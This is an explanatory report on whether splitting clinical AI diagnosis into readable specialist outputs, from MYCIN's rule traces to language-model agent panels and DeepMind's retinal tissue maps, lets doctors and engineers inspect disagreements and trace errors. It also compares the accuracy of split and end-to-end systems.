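# Intermediate specialist outputs in clinical AI: whether splitting the reasoning makes disagreements inspectable

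## What intermediate specialist outputs are and why they might help

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) systems take in patient data, such as a scan, blood results or a doctor's notes, and return a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation about care. Many go from the data to the answer in one pass. Others first produce partial results that have a clinical meaning of their own, such as a map of the tissues in a scan or the written opinion of a "neurology agent", and then build the answer from them. An intermediate output is a partial result like these that a person can read. A specialist is a component that produces one kind of intermediate output. It may be a trained network, a software tool, or a language model instructed to take on a role.

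Developers often claim that these systems have benefits beyond accuracy. They reason that a doctor who can read the intermediate outputs can see where they disagree and where a mistake came in. In this report, inspectability means a reviewer's ability to see those disagreements and errors and act on them.

### One patient, two systems

An invented patient, a woman of 71, has been short of breath for three weeks. Her file contains a chest radiograph, a set of blood results and a list of medicines. The list includes nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic she has taken daily for a year to prevent bladder infections. Long courses occasionally inflame the lungs, and this has happened to her, though nobody knows it yet.

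Developers train an end-to-end model to go from raw input to final answer, with no partial result for a person to read. Here it returns "heart failure, probability 0.83". If the doctor doubts that, she has to work up the case from the beginning, because the output doesn't show whether any error comes from the film, the blood results or the medicines.

A split system, which derives its final answer from intermediate outputs, also returns heart failure at 0.83, but it shows three specialist outputs above the answer. The image specialist reports fluid in both lungs. The blood specialist reports a low level of natriuretic peptide, a hormone that a strained heart releases, and rates heart failure unlikely. The medicines specialist lists nitrofurantoin, with a note on lung injury. A low peptide level is hard to reconcile with fluid from a failing heart, so the doctor rechecks the film and decides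 that the shadowing looks more like inflammation than fluid. She replaces the image specialist's output with her own reading and has the system recompute its answer. This is a correction, which research papers usually call an intervention.

Both systems made the same mistake with the same confidence. Only the split one gave the doctor a place to start looking.

### Networks, language models and agents

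A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, arranged in layers. During training, a program gives it examples with known answers and adjusts the values until its outputs are close to those answers. *Deep learning* uses networks with many layers. In its description of work on eye scans, *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* explains that these layers extract features from the data automatically. An end-to-end network produces many intermediate results, because each layer passes numbers to the next, but no one has given those numbers a clinical meaning, and a doctor who looked at them would learn nothing about the patient.

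A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text that produces new text in response to written instructions. If the instructions begin "you are a radiologist", the model tends to write as a radiologist might. This specialty name, or role label, changes the instructions but not the network, so a "radiologist" and a "cardiologist" running on the same model share the same training text.

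Medical papers use the terms *agent* and *multi-agent system* inconsistently. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (Spieser, Balapour and colleagues, 2026) gives the common definition of an agent as autonomous software that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts toward a goal. A multi-agent system is several agents working together. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review of 557 studies, included systems based on the mechanisms researchers had built, whatever the researchers called them. That seems the right policy, because some medical "agents" query databases and run code, while others are a language model with a role label and a question.

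### Three ways to split a diagnosis

Staged networks pass the output of one trained network to the next. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018), for example, describes a system in which one network turns an eye scan into a map of tissue types and another turns the map into a referral recommendation. The map is an image, so an eye specialist can compare it with the original scan.

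A concept bottleneck model uses an image to predict concepts that people have named, then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this on knee radiographs from a large study of people at risk of osteoarthritis, with 36,369 data points. The final output was a severity grade, and the concepts were features that radiologists look for in a worn joint, such as bone spurs. Each film had its own concept labels, so two knees with the same grade could have different concepts. The concepts can therefore give a reader information about an individual knee beyond its grade.

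The newest form is a panel of language models. An orchestrator decides which specialists see the case, each specialist writes an opinion, and a synthesis step turns the opinions into one answer. The specialists are usually distinguished by role labels, and the same model often does all three jobs under different instructions. Some panels divide the work by medical specialty and others by clinical sign. *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (Wu, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one specialist for each of seven warning signs.

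These designs differ in the input to their final step. In the retinal system, the referral network uses the tissue map, and a concept bottleneck model predicts the diagnosis from the concepts, so any information from the original input must pass through the intermediate output to affect the answer. But a panel's synthesis step commonly receives the original question along with the opinions, so the language model can answer without using them.

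### From rule traces to panels

People wanted to see the steps in a program's reasoning before any of these designs existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It stored its knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. One rule reads roughly as follows in the program's own English translation: if the organism is Gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

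*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN then displays the rule it is working on. It has already established the organism's staining, shape and oxygen needs, and if the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule points to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal that the rule serves. Typing HOW shows the grounds for an earlier conclusion, and in one case the explanation ends with "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered. The dialogue relies on a history tree, which records every goal, the rules tried for it, whether each rule succeeded, and why any failed.

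This began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, written by members of the project, reports that Edward Shortliffe added a command to show the current rule in raw code, and that the group then noticed that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a physician. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who belonged to an M.I.T. group working on kidney disease, pushed them further. He wanted the program to identify the steps and facts of a deduction for the expert "so that he can correct one or more of them if necessary". The present argument for intermediate outputs is essentially the same.

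MYCIN displayed the rule it had just used, so its explanation always matched its computation, an advantage that later systems lack. But the trace left out the reason for believing the rule. A doctor could see which step MYCIN had taken but had no means of judging it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* counts this missing support knowledge among the main causes of MYCIN's poor explanations. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that the links between findings and hypotheses are compressed models of disease and can be supported only by appealing to the deeper knowledge they compress.

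Rule-based programs were also, in the words of Fan and colleagues, "transparent but brittle", because people had to write and maintain every rule. Deep learning removed that work, but it also removed the readable steps. Language models produce readable steps again, or at least text that looks like them.

*MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early medical panel of this kind. For a multiple-choice medical question, the system asks one language model to name relevant specialties, typically five for the question and two for the answer options. The same model then writes an analysis in each specialist role and combines the analyses into a summary report. In each role, it then votes to approve the report or proposes changes, and the system revises the report and repeats the vote until every role approves or five attempts have passed. A final call to the model picks the answer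 using the question, the options and the final report, but not the individual analyses or objections. If the attempts run out, the last revision goes forward without a vote, though the paper still describes the report as unanimous.

*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) sets the size of the panel by the difficulty of the question. A moderator model rates the question, then sends an easy one to a single model, a moderate one to a team that discusses it, and a hard one to a sequence of teams that write reports. The paper's example of a moderate case is a photograph of a tumour cut in section. The "pathologist", "radiologist" and "endocrinologist" answer fibrosis, the "surgeon" and "oncologist" answer haemorrhage, and the moderator chooses haemorrhage. A reader of the log can see this disagreement and the moderator's stated reasons for overruling the pathologist on a question of pathology,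 which is a good reason to keep the log. The log alone cannot show whether those stated reasons had any part in producing the decision.

### The argument and its six conditions

In its strongest form, the case for inspectability is that splitting a diagnosis into smaller claims gives people something they can check immediately. The truth about a diagnosis may emerge weeks later, or never, but a competent person can check "fluid in both lungs" against the film now. Splitting can also reveal an error before anyone knows the right answer, because when two outputs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. An end-to-end model may give a wrong answer with high confidence and show no outward sign of the error. Once a reviewer finds the fault, she may only need to correct one value for this patient, and engineers may only need to repair one component for the next. Hospitals already divide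 the work this way when a radiologist and a pathologist send separate reports to the doctor who decides.

This reasoning is reasonable, but it depends on six assumptions that are easier to test one at a time. Each can fail while the other five hold, as the example of the breathless patient shows.

1. Each output means what its name says. Suppose the "fluid" output responds partly to the portable X-ray machine that staff use for the sickest patients. It then carries information about the answer beyond its name, which researchers call leakage, and the doctor is checking a word that does not describe what the network measured.
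2. The final answer depends on the outputs. Suppose all three lines are accurate, but the synthesis step takes "heart failure" from the referral letter and would return it whatever the specialists wrote. The stated reasoning then lacks faithfulness, the degree to which it is what produced the answer.
3. The specialists' errors differ enough for disagreement to be informative. Suppose three role labels run on one model that has never picked up the link between nitrofurantoin and the lungs. All three opinions favour heart failure. This is false consensus: agreement that does not come from separate checks of the evidence.
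4. Disagreement reaches the reader. Suppose the blood specialist's objection is on file, but the doctor's screen shows only a summary, "findings consistent with heart failure".
5. The record allows a reviewer to identify the faulty step. Suppose the doctor sees the clash between film and blood, but the system did not store which film the image specialist received. A misreading and a mix-up of patients now look the same, and error localisation, the tracing of a wrong answer to the component and step where it began, comes to a halt.
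6. Clinicians do all this in the time they have, and act well on it. Suppose everything is on the screen and the doctor, with four minutes left, puts the low peptide level down to a laboratory error.

How many of the six a system needs depends on who is using its outputs. An engineer reviewing last month's failures has time to open the full log, so the summary on the doctor's screen hardly matters to her. She mostly needs outputs whose stated meaning is accurate, a final answer that depends on them, and a record that lets her trace a failure to the faulty step. A hospital that only wants to send contested cases to a second reader can partly do so if disagreements are informative and reach somebody. The claim developers tend to make is about a doctor at the bedside, and it requires all six.

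Splitting the reasoning also has drawbacks. Each extra component is another place to look for a mistake, but it can also introduce one. Spieser and colleagues warn of cascading errors, in which the panel amplifies something one specialist made up early on. They also estimate that multi-agent systems use 15 to 50 times as many tokens as a single model. Fan and colleagues accept that a panel may "expose disagreement between agents", but say its value depends on whether the roles match real requirements of the task and whether the exchange adds evidence or merely repeats the model's output.

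### Inspectability, accuracy and trust

The papers report a lot of evidence about accuracy, but a system can become more accurate without its reasoning becoming easier to inspect. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, Tang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 86.7% over nine sets of questions, against 83.0% for the best single-model method that was also given no examples. In a separate breakdown on US licensing-exam questions, the role-labelled analyses raised accuracy from 55% to 62%, the summary added three percentage points and the rounds of voting added two more. Tang and colleagues also claim better "faithfulness and interpretability", and offer worked examples as support.

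The reviews differ on how far the wider literature fills that gap. Spieser and colleagues list explainability among the improvements that multi-agent systems have already demonstrated, but they prioritized studies that reported gains over a single agent, so their review is poorly suited to showing how often the gains fail to appear. Fan and colleagues, whose account looks more reliable on this point, included a broader range of studies. They found that most studies measure task performance, while fewer test, and less consistently, whether a reader can trace the evidence or whether the system recovers from an error.

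Gaining a physician's trust is a different goal from helping them understand or debug a program. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by MYCIN's developers, lists acceptance and persuasion separately from understanding and debugging as reasons for a program to explain itself. It also mentions a survey of 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation program. The ranking is evidence that physicians want explanations, but not that explanations help them catch more mistakes. A fluent explanation may lead them to accept a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Intermediate outputs can also be useful by lowering a doctor's trust in the system, as they were in the case of the woman with the inflamed lungs.

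## A worked case: seven specialists for headache warning signs

Most headaches are harmless, but a few come from a bleed, an infection or a tumour and need urgent attention. Wu and colleagues built a headache system with one specialist per warning sign and published their full account of it in the medical informatics journal JAMIA in June 2026. The system is small enough to examine part by part, and the paper includes some of its raw output.

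The team read ten North American guidelines, extracted 141 features linked to dangerous headaches, and kept seven that the guidelines consistently flagged:

- thunderclap headache, which is severe and comes on suddenly
- meningismus, meaning a stiff neck and other signs that the membranes around the brain are irritated
- papilledema, a swelling of the optic nerve at the back of the eye
- signs of temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that can cause blindness
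- systemic illness, such as an infection or a weakened immune system
- a focal neurological deficit, such as weakness in one arm
- the first or worst headache of the patient's life, at age 40 or over

### From case description to list of warning signs

The input is a description of the patient in ordinary prose. The orchestrator returns a short structured record with three fields. For one patient in the paper they contain the following:

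- **next**, the specialists to call: only meningismus.
- **why**, a reason of at most 30 words: "patient has meningismus with stiff neck and signs of meningeal irritation".
- **evidence**, quotations from the description: among them fever, vomiting, a stiff neck, and spinal fluid with 46 white cells per microlitre and low glucose.

The meningismus specialist then analyses the same description and returns yes or no with an explanation. When the orchestrator selects several specialists, they run in parallel. All of them use the same language model as the orchestrator, with different instructions. The researchers tried two versions of the specialists' instructions. The short version contains only the question of whether the patient has the sign. The longer version adds criteria from guidelines: a definition, phrases to look for, and a rule for answering yes.

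Small models sometimes output that they will call a specialist and then don't call it, so a piece of code called the fan-out function looks for missed specialists and runs them. Wu and colleagues describe this function inconsistently. In one passage, it runs specialists that the orchestrator selected but that never ran. In the caption to their diagram, it works out from the patient's description which specialists the orchestrator should have called. Only the second version could help when the orchestrator never selected the right specialist. Wu and colleagues also write that the system skips unrelated specialists, but that it gave a yes or no for all seven signs in the test, so a skipped specialist presumably counted as a no.

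The last step gathers the answers, evidence and explanations into one result. The paper's introduction mentions resolving discrepancies and recommending referral, but the output in the test was just the set of signs marked yes. A reader can therefore trace each sign in the result to one specialist, which is an advantage over the panel of Tang and colleagues, where a final call to the model picks the answer.

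During the run, the system stores the patient's description, the messages, the routing decision, the lists of pending and completed specialists, and each specialist's output. These records and a saved log of everything the program printed for that case make up the full trace.

The trace will rarely contain a disagreement between specialists, because each answers a different question, and a patient can easily have a stiff neck without a thunderclap headache. The contradiction to look for is between the orchestrator and a specialist, for example if the orchestrator's routing reason is that the patient has meningismus but the meningismus specialist returns no. Wu and colleagues leave consistency checks and negotiation between specialists to future work.

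### Where an error can enter

**Routing.** The orchestrator may leave out a specialist that the patient needed. The routing record includes a reason for the specialists the orchestrator selected, but has no field for why it left the others out. The patient with a stiff neck also had a fever, yet the orchestrator did not call the systemic-illness specialist. A doctor can see that omission in the record, but can't find the reason for it.

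The instructions tell each specialist to rely on the description and to justify its answer with a passage or a paraphrase. A doctor can check a quoted passage in seconds. But if the specialist overlooks a passage, the explanation won't include it, and the doctor has to reread the whole description to find it.

A specialist can follow its instructions exactly and still give a bad answer. The written criterion for thunderclap headache includes pain that peaks within one hour. ICHD-3, the international classification of headache disorders, requires the primary form, which has no underlying disease, to peak in under one minute. The one-hour limit may come from the Ottawa rule, an emergency-department checklist for bleeding around the brain. According to *Updates on aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage*, the rule applies to severe headaches that peak within an hour and lists thunderclap headache,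 "instantly peaking pain", as a separate danger sign.

The choice of limit affects which patients the system flags. According to *Other primary headaches*, a one-minute limit captures up to 75% of thunderclap headaches and a five-minute limit captures 95%, so a loose limit may be a sensible precaution. But the specialist would also answer yes for a headache that built up over 40 minutes, with an accurate quotation and a faultless explanation, and a doctor who disagreed might have to read the specialist's instructions to find out why. The same instructions list "first or worst headache of patient's life" among the phrases to look for, although another specialist covers that sign, so one sentence in the description could produce two positive answers that look like separate findings.

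**Aggregation.** Small models also return badly formatted text, and the code has several fallback methods for extracting an answer from it. If one of them drops or misreads an answer, an engineer should be able to find the fault in the log by comparing the specialist's original message with the final result.

Wu and colleagues warn that the design "introduces additional opportunities for cascading errors", and give misrouting as an example. With only seven specialists, the obvious remedy is to run all of them on every patient, which would take more computing time but remove the routing decision.

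### The missing meningismus entry

The paper shows two models' results for the same patient, a 39-year-old man with cryptococcosis, a fungal infection, who was taking drugs that suppress the immune system. The experts had labelled his case with systemic illness and meningismus. Qwen-30b, the largest model in the test, lists both signs. Llama-3.1-8b lists only systemic illness, with the explanation "Patient has cryptococcosis."

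Wu and colleagues write that Llama "failed to recognize the associated meningismus". That may be what happened, but the printed output doesn't establish it. Neither model's result includes a "no" for any sign, so a reader cannot distinguish a specialist that returned no from one that never ran. The full trace should separate at least four explanations:

| What happened | What the trace should contain |
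|---|---|
| The orchestrator never selected the meningismus specialist | No meningismus in the routing record or the list of completed specialists |
| The orchestrator selected it, but the call failed | Meningismus in the routing record, with an error or no output |
| The specialist ran and returned no | A "no" and an explanation in the specialist's output |
| The specialist returned yes, but the code lost the answer | A "yes" in the original message and no entry in the final result |

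Each failure would need a different repair. An engineer would change the routing instructions in the first case and the calling code in the second. If the specialist returned no, she would check its criterion or try a stronger model. If the specialist returned yes but the code lost the answer, she would fix the extraction. A doctor who has only the final result can't tell which repair is needed.

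Even with the trace, a "no" would not clearly have been a mistake. The patient's age, history and drug doses match those in *Progressive cutaneous Cryptococcosis complicated with meningitis in a myasthenia gravis patient* (Nguyen, Altibi and colleagues, 2017), a case report from Vietnam. His doctors found "no neck stiffness" on admission, yet wrote after 11 days of treatment that "the meningeal signs disappeared". His spinal fluid contained 112 white cells per microlitre and tested positive for *Cryptococcus*, so he had meningitis. Whether he had meningismus depends on whether the criterion requires a physical sign or accepts the infection itself. The experts accepted the infection, but a specialist looking for a stiff neck could reasonably have returned "no".

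Qwen's explanation correctly cites the spinal fluid but gives headache as an example of a meningeal sign, which would count in favour of meningismus for every patient in a headache study. The two models also marked systemic illness for different reasons: Llama cited the infection and Qwen the immunosuppressive drugs. One benefit of the explanations is that readers can see this difference. The researchers did not score it, because they compared only the signs marked yes with the experts' labels.

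Missing one of the two signs may not have changed this man's care, because either should have prompted a doctor to investigate him. *Headache Attributed to Infection* lists a history of immunosuppression, along with fever and neck stiffness, among the most predictive signs of central nervous system infection.

### What the test measured

The researchers tested the system on 90 published cases of secondary headache, meaning headache caused by another condition. They took 70 from PMC-Patients, which *A large-scale dataset of patient summaries for retrieval-based clinical decision support systems* describes as 167,000 patient summaries extracted from medical articles. One headache specialist labelled the cases, a second reviewed the labels, and the two settled disagreements by discussion. The 2025 preprint by Wu and colleagues mentions only one expert labeller but reports the same scores. Either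 the second review changed no labels that affected the scores, or the preprint described the procedure incompletely.

The main measure was the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the system's flags that are correct and recall (R) is the share of the true flags that it finds. For the man with cryptococcosis, Llama raised one flag, which was correct, so its precision was 1. He had two true flags, so its recall was 0.5 and its F1 was about 0.67. Flagging all seven signs for him would have given a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/7, for an F1 of about 0.44.

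The researchers calculated F1 for each patient and averaged the results. They tested five open models, all small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They tested each model alone and as a split system, with the short questions and with the written criteria.

| Model | Single, short questions | Single, written criteria | Split, short questions | Split, written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
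| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | **0.605** |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | **0.568** |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | **0.603** |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | **0.594** |
| Llama-3.1-8b | **0.530** | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

Splitting the task alone, with short questions, lowered the score of every model except Qwen-30b, and Qwen-8b fell from 0.557 to 0.376. Adding written criteria without splitting lowered the scores of all five models. Using both together gave the best score in four of the five, perhaps because a small model copes better with one set of criteria at a time than with seven. If so, the orchestrator may have contributed little, but the researchers did not test seven separate questions without an orchestrator.

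Wu and colleagues claim that the combination "consistently produced the highest F1 scores across all evaluated models". This is not true for Llama, where the single model with short questions scored 0.530 and the split system 0.519. With 90 cases, that gap is too small to show that splitting did harm. They also claim that smaller models gained more, but the table does not support this. With written criteria in both arms, splitting added 0.110 for Qwen-30b, the largest model, and 0.011 for Llama, one of the two smallest.

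The researchers say a screening tool should put recall first, because a missed warning sign is worse than a false alarm. The best split system had no advantage in recall, and splitting mainly reduced false flags. Qwen-30b found an average of 79.6% of each patient's true flags when split with written criteria, and 80.6% as a single model with short questions.

The team acknowledges that an F1 of 0.605 is too low for clinical use and that published cases may be tidier or stranger than a family doctor's notes. Two other limits seem more serious. Every patient in the test had a secondary headache, so the scores don't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm over an ordinary migraine. Some case descriptions also include the results of investigations that a warning sign is supposed to prompt. Qwen's evidence for meningismus, for example, came from a lumbar puncture, and a family doctor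 deciding whether to refer the patient would not have that result.

### Interpretability and the MERLIN prototype

The paper says its experimental design allows "direct measurement" of whether splitting improves interpretability, but the only measurements it reports are precision, recall and F1. The researchers did not score the explanations, ask doctors to find errors using the trace, or compare their success with that of doctors who saw only the answer. Their evidence for transparency is the design itself and a few examples of the system's output.

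The developers have since built the system into MERLIN, a prototype web application that runs entirely on local computers. PittNAIL's *Portfolio*, a page from their research group, advertises "transparent, explainable diagnostic assistance" for urgent referrals. MERLIN displays the flow of information and the specialists' reasoning as it runs, so a doctor would see more than a list of flags. Wu and colleagues leave evaluating it in clinical work to a future study.

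They expect the system to be most useful in the background, continuously reviewing medical notes and flagging patients for further evaluation. A doctor could then open the reasoning behind a flag and dismiss a false alarm. But if the orchestrator failed to call the right specialist and the system raised no flag, the doctor would have no reason to open that patient's trace.

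## Split and end-to-end prediction compared

The headache test compared a split system with single language models, but not with a trained end-to-end model. Other studies come closer to measuring what a developer gives up by making a system produce readable partial results. In theory, splitting could make predictions worse because the intermediate output may drop information the final step needs, and errors may compound from one step to the next.

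### Information loss

Call the patient's true diagnosis Y, the raw data X, and the intermediate output, computed from the raw data, Z. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

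Processing the data cannot add information about the diagnosis. The two sides are equal only if Z keeps all the information X contains about Y.

Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a certain disease, and the scan always shows which patients have it. The scan then provides one bit of information about the diagnosis. A specialist reduces the scan to whether fluid is present. Everyone with the disease has fluid, but so do half of the others. The specialist's output therefore provides only about 0.31 bits, and no classifier using only this output can be right about more than 75% of patients.

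The inequality is a weaker argument against split systems than it looks, partly because it applies equally to the layers of an end-to-end network. But training pushes an end-to-end network to keep whatever helps predict the answer, whereas in a split system people choose the tissues or concepts and may omit a feature nobody thought to name. The inequality also concerns the information available in principle, and a network trained on a few thousand scans won't extract all of it. If the intermediate output removes irrelevant variation between scanners, the next network has an easier pattern to learn, and accuracy can rise even though information is lost.

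A panel can avoid the loss if its synthesis step also receives the original case, because its answer then doesn't have to depend on the specialists' opinions.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a chain has n steps, each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The chain is then right with probability pⁿ. With five steps that are each right 95% of the time, that probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

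This formula does not apply to specialists working in parallel, because none of them takes another's output as its input and the synthesis step can reach the right answer even when one of them is wrong. If five specialists answered the same question, each with 95% accuracy and independent errors, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time. That figure depends heavily on independence, which is unlikely when the five specialists are one language model given five role labels. The formula still applies in part when specialists answer different questions. Seven warning-sign specialists, each 95% accurate, would get the complete list right for about 70% of patients, although each mistake would spoil only one item.

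A strict chain can also do better than the formula predicts if developers train the second step on the actual output of the first, because the second step can then learn to allow for the first one's consistent mistakes.

### The retinal study

DeepMind, Google's AI company, and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London trained their retinal system in this way and also built an end-to-end version, so their study is the clearest direct comparison. The input is an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina made with near-infrared light. The output is a referral at one of four levels: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

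The first network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes. Some are normal anatomy, some are signs of disease such as fluid within the retina, and three are artefacts, including the gap that a blink leaves. To train it, eye specialists outlined the tissues by hand in 877 scans. They marked only about three of the 128 slices in each, which De Fauw and colleagues equate to the work of marking about 21 complete scans.

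The team trained the second network on maps that the first network had produced from 14,884 scans with known diagnoses and referral decisions. The second network therefore learned from maps that contained the first network's errors.

The team tested the split system on 997 new patients and determined the right referral for each from the full medical record, including what doctors learned after the first visit. The system was wrong about 55 of them, or 5.5%. The two best of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% when they worked from the scan alone. The system never assigned a patient who needed urgent referral to observation only.

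The end-to-end network predicted the referral directly from the raw scan. It had nearly the same architecture as the second network and learned from the same 14,884 cases. Its error rate was also 5.5%.

A tie on 997 patients doesn't rule out a small real difference. By the paper's calculation, an expert's error rate had to be below 3.9% or above 7.3% to differ significantly from the system's. The split system also had the hand-marked scans as extra training material, and it averaged 25 predictions per scan, from five copies of each network, while the end-to-end version averaged five. With equal resources, an end-to-end system might have come out slightly ahead. The tie also weakens the paper's argument that splitting is useful because a single network typically needs millions of labelled scans, since the end-to-end version matched the split system with 14,884.

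For these four referral levels, then, the tissue map seems to have kept nearly all the information that mattered. De Fauw and colleagues don't expect this to hold everywhere. Their map gives each point a single label, and they suggest that other diseases may require several labels per point, or a continuous measure of something like inflammation. Such additions would reduce the information loss but would probably make the map harder to read.

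### Five maps of one scan

Parts of an OCT scan can be so unclear that even an expert cannot tell which tissue they show. The team therefore trained five copies of the first network on the same scans, with different random starting values and the examples in a different order. Each copy produces a complete tissue map, and the five maps agree where the image is clear but may differ where it is ambiguous. A doctor can play the maps as a video, in which the doubtful regions stand out because their labels change.

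This kind of disagreement is useful because it points to a place in the scan. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all five copies were trained on the same hand-marked slices and would tend to reproduce any mistakes in them.

One of the paper's examples is an 84-year-old man with geographic atrophy, a late stage of macular degeneration in which retinal cells die off in patches. He needed a routine referral, but the system recommended an urgent one because, besides the atrophy, it found signs of possible new blood vessels. The map showed reflective material beneath the retina, which De Fauw and colleagues interpret as a sign of earlier vessel growth. A specialist could go to that spot and judge whether the vessels were still a threat, instead of searching the whole scan for the reason behind the urgent recommendation.

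The second network is also a deep network with no readable steps. A doctor can see the tissue map it received, but not why it weighed the tissues as it did.

### Moving to a second scanner

The strongest evidence for splitting comes from the team's attempt to use the system on another manufacturer's scanner, whose images have noticeably higher contrast. Before the team made any changes, the system's referral error rate was 46.6% on scans from 116 patients. The cause was visible in the tissue maps, where the first network had labelled unfamiliar structures as additional retinal layers, and its five copies had produced strongly different maps of the same scan.

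Specialists then marked slices from 152 of the new machine's scans, and the team retrained the first network on scans from both machines without changing the second network. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four of 116 patients. Five retina specialists, who also had the patients' notes and a photograph of the retina, made two to four errors each.

This repair needed no new training scans with referral labels, which take a lot of work to produce because someone has to establish how each patient's case turned out. The team used another 112 scans from the new machine to choose the network's settings. In a smaller trial with 61 scans from a third machine, six hand-marked scans were enough to cut the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

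De Fauw and colleagues report the end-to-end network's results only for the first scanner. It would presumably have performed poorly on the new images too, and retraining it would have required scans with referral labels, though the study doesn't show how many. The study does establish that engineers can use an intermediate output to find a faulty component and replace it without changing the rest.

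The study contains no comparable evidence about doctors. The eight experts made their referrals from the scans without seeing the maps, so the study did not measure how often a reader would catch a wrong recommendation by looking at a map. The paper suggests that a clinician could reject a recommendation when a poor image had obviously spoiled the map. This is plausible, but less obvious errors would be harder to catch, and in those cases the reader may be the one who is mistaken. Even with all the available information, the eight experts agreed with one another on only 63.5% of cases.

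### Chained language models

Later clinical comparisons also find that splitting need not reduce accuracy. The concept bottleneck model for knee radiographs graded arthritis about as well as an end-to-end network. Accuracy is less assured when developers chain ready-made language models together, because no step has been trained on the output of the one before.

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested such chains on the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The researchers divided the work into three jobs. One model requested examinations and tests, the next classified each blood result as high, normal or low, and the last ranked the possible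 diagnoses. They compared 26 chains with eight single models that each did all three jobs.

The chains outperformed single models mainly on the intermediate tasks. When the researchers compared each chain with each single model, the chain won 87.5% of the comparisons on reading blood results but only 52.9% on diagnostic accuracy, which is barely better than chance. According to the paper's abstract, multi-agent systems "generally outperformed single agents", but the data do not support that for the diagnosis itself.

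The researchers also built a "best of breed" chain. They used half the patients to find the best model for each of the three jobs, then tested the combined chain on the other half. It classified 85.5% of blood results correctly, but its diagnostic accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 77.4% for a top chain assembled without this selection. It beat only two of the 25 other chains. Its diagnosis model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had scored 78% on the first half of the patients when it did all three jobs alone.

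Bedi and colleagues attribute the drop to poor information flow and compatibility between the models. They had picked the test-ordering model partly because it was economical, so the diagnosing model may have lacked results from tests it would have ordered itself. Compounding errors cannot fully explain the drop, because chains built from weaker components performed better. An engineer who checked the components one at a time, looking only at their scores, would have had no reason to suspect this system.

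### Panels against single models and trained networks

Tang et al. and Kim et al. both reported that their panels were more accurate than single models. Whether that advantage holds depends largely on how well researchers instruct the single model.

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four panels, including those two, with single language models and with conventional networks trained for each task. The single models were prompted in several ways, including chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and self-consistency, in which it does this several times and the most common answer is used. The table gives the best result in each category. The first four rows give the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The last two give AUROC scores, the percentage chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome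 above one who did not, with 50 equal to guessing.

| Task | Trained network | Single language model | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing-exam questions | 36.6 | **89.9** | 85.3 |
| Questions on research abstracts | 70.4 | 83.4 | **83.9** |
| Questions on pathology images | **91.4** | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| Questions on radiology images | **89.1** | 69.6 | 77.1 |
| Death in hospital, from records | **94.3** | 86.0 | 82.9 |
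| Readmission within 30 days | **82.5** | 73.9 | 68.9 |

On the exam questions, Tang and colleagues' panel scored 85.3%, compared with 77.5% for a single model that answered directly. The same single model reached 87.3% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 89.9% when it also voted over several attempts. Most of the panel's gain seems to have come from extra reasoning, which a single model can do without roles.

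On the radiology images, the best panel scored more than seven points higher than the best single-model method. A panel also raised the AUROC for predicting death in hospital from 76.9 to 82.9 compared with the same underlying model working alone, although a different single model, GPT-4o, reached 86.0. Each test had only about 200 questions or patients, so differences of a point or two mean little. The trained networks' lead over the panels on images and hospital records is too large to explain by small samples, so a hospital that chose a panel for its readable opinions would lose a good deal of accuracy on those tasks.

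Results are similar on harder questions. *TAGS* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 862 medical questions that earlier researchers had selected because strong models usually failed them. GPT-4o answered 18.0% correctly with no special instructions and 25.3% with chain-of-thought and voting. With the same model, Tang and colleagues' panel scored 20.0% and Kim and colleagues' panel scored 16.1%. The paper's own system scored highest, at 31.8%. It pairs a "generalist" with a "specialist" over two rounds, and the same model then rates how well each of the four lines of reasoning supports its answer. The system also looks up similar questions in a library of 32,682 worked examples, so the gain can't be credited to the two roles alone. The developers also tested their own system, and the questions probably understate what single models can do, since the selection removed the ones they usually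 get right.

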